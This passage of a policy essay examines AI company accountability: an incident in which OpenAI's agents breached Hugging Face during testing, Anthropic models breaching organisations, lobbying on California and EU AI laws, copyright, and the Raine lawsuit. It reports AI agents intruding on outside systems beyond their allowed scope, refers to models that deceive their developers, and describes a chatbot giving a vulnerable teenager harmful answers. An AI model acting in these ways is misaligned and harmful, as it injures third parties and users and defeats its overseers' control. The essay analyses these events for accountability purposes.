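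OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own, but not quickly. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It published a technical report in August, alongside independent reports by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The word "misconfigured" at least draws attention to the people who set up the tests, though it can still make a management failure sound like a wrong setting.

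The incident burdened some parties more than others. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack it had done nothing to invite. OpenAI lost time to its self-imposed training pauses, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Hugging Face had the staff to notice the intrusion and tell the public, but patients who use a government health portal have no way to monitor it, so they depend on the agency and the AI company to tell them about a break-in.

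The word "rogue" seems to have done little to deflect blame from OpenAI, since investigators, journalists and a senator all asked what the company had done wrong. Accountability was weaker later, when OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training.

### Which laws the companies support

Regulatory capture would shift responsibility more permanently than a court filing or a headline, because companies could get the shift written into law. One version of the charge is that large companies talk about catastrophe to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Another is that they accept rules on distant dangers but resist rules that would make them pay for present harms. The companies' positions on actual laws can help test both claims.

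| Rule or dispute | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill on catastrophic risk | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Google and Meta opposed it |
| SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed it | Industry associations opposed it |
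| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Training on copyrighted work | Asked the White House to protect it | Defended it in court as fair use | Google also asked the White House to protect it |

#### Laws on catastrophic risk

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. It argued that the federal government should handle the matter and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. This opposition suggests that OpenAI had not been warning of extinction in order to get such rules. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

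The idea that these laws protect big companies from small ones also fits poorly with what the laws require. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to a start-up with ten employees.

There is better evidence that companies try to soften the rules. Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to rely less on penalties before any harm had occurred, and legislators made several of the changes it sought. One could call this capture, although Anthropic then supported the bill, which most of its rivals opposed. Whether the changes weakened the bill or made it workable depends on whether punishing a company only after a disaster would be enough.

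#### Laws on present harms

The record on chatbots is mixed. In 2025, California legislators passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Technology trade groups campaigned against it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder law on companion chatbots the same day, and OpenAI welcomed it. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed to back a joint ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. By then OpenAI was facing the Raine lawsuit, so it had a strong reason to look cooperative.

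The companies were more united on copyright. OpenAI and Google told the White House in 2025 that AI developers needed to be able to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic, which supported laws on catastrophic risk more strongly than the others, fought authors in court and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. xAI's decision to sign only part of the EU code is the clearest example of a company accepting rules on severe future dangers while rejecting rules on copyright and transparency.

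OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act shows how an argument about safety can shift responsibility from a model's developer to the organisations that use it. In 2022, according to documents obtained by TIME magazine, OpenAI told European officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. This would leave most duties with the employer or hospital that used the model. That is reasonable if the hospital uses the model for an unsuitable purpose, but much less so if the model itself has a fault that only OpenAI can find. The final Act did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is unclear.

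These positions give some support to the charge that companies prefer rules on future dangers to rules that cost them money now. They do not show that companies used talk of catastrophe to get the rules they preferred. On copyright, OpenAI instead cited competition with China.

### When safety rules make companies answer

Safety language can also make it easier to hold a company responsible. The Raine family's lawyers built much of their case from the Model Spec, published test scores and OpenAI's own post saying that its safeguards could weaken. They would have had less evidence if OpenAI had published nothing. But treating every admission of a fault as proof of guilt, like making careless accusations of ethics-washing, could push companies into silence.

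*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) divides accountability into steps: a request for information, a response, an outside judgement, a sanction and a change to the system.

Incident reports help with the early steps. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. A death like Adam's would be hard to fit into the definition, because a chatbot that gives a harmful answer has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

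Outside investigations can provide an independent judgement. METR published details about the agents' behaviour that Hugging Face could not have discovered alone. But METR could not fine OpenAI or order the company to change its tests, and future investigators will need OpenAI's cooperation unless a law gives them access.

Illinois has made audits mandatory, which is an improvement on the voluntary White House accord. But the audits would help users like Adam only if auditors also had to check how a chatbot behaves in long conversations with vulnerable people.

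Courts can go further than an auditor by compelling a company to hand over documents, hearing both sides, awarding damages and ordering changes to a product. The Raines want damages and new safeguards for children, so their lawsuit could achieve what many safety laws do not, but only slowly and after a death. A law that required companies to test for such failures before launch and gave injured users access to the results would make it easier to prevent another death or prove who was responsible.
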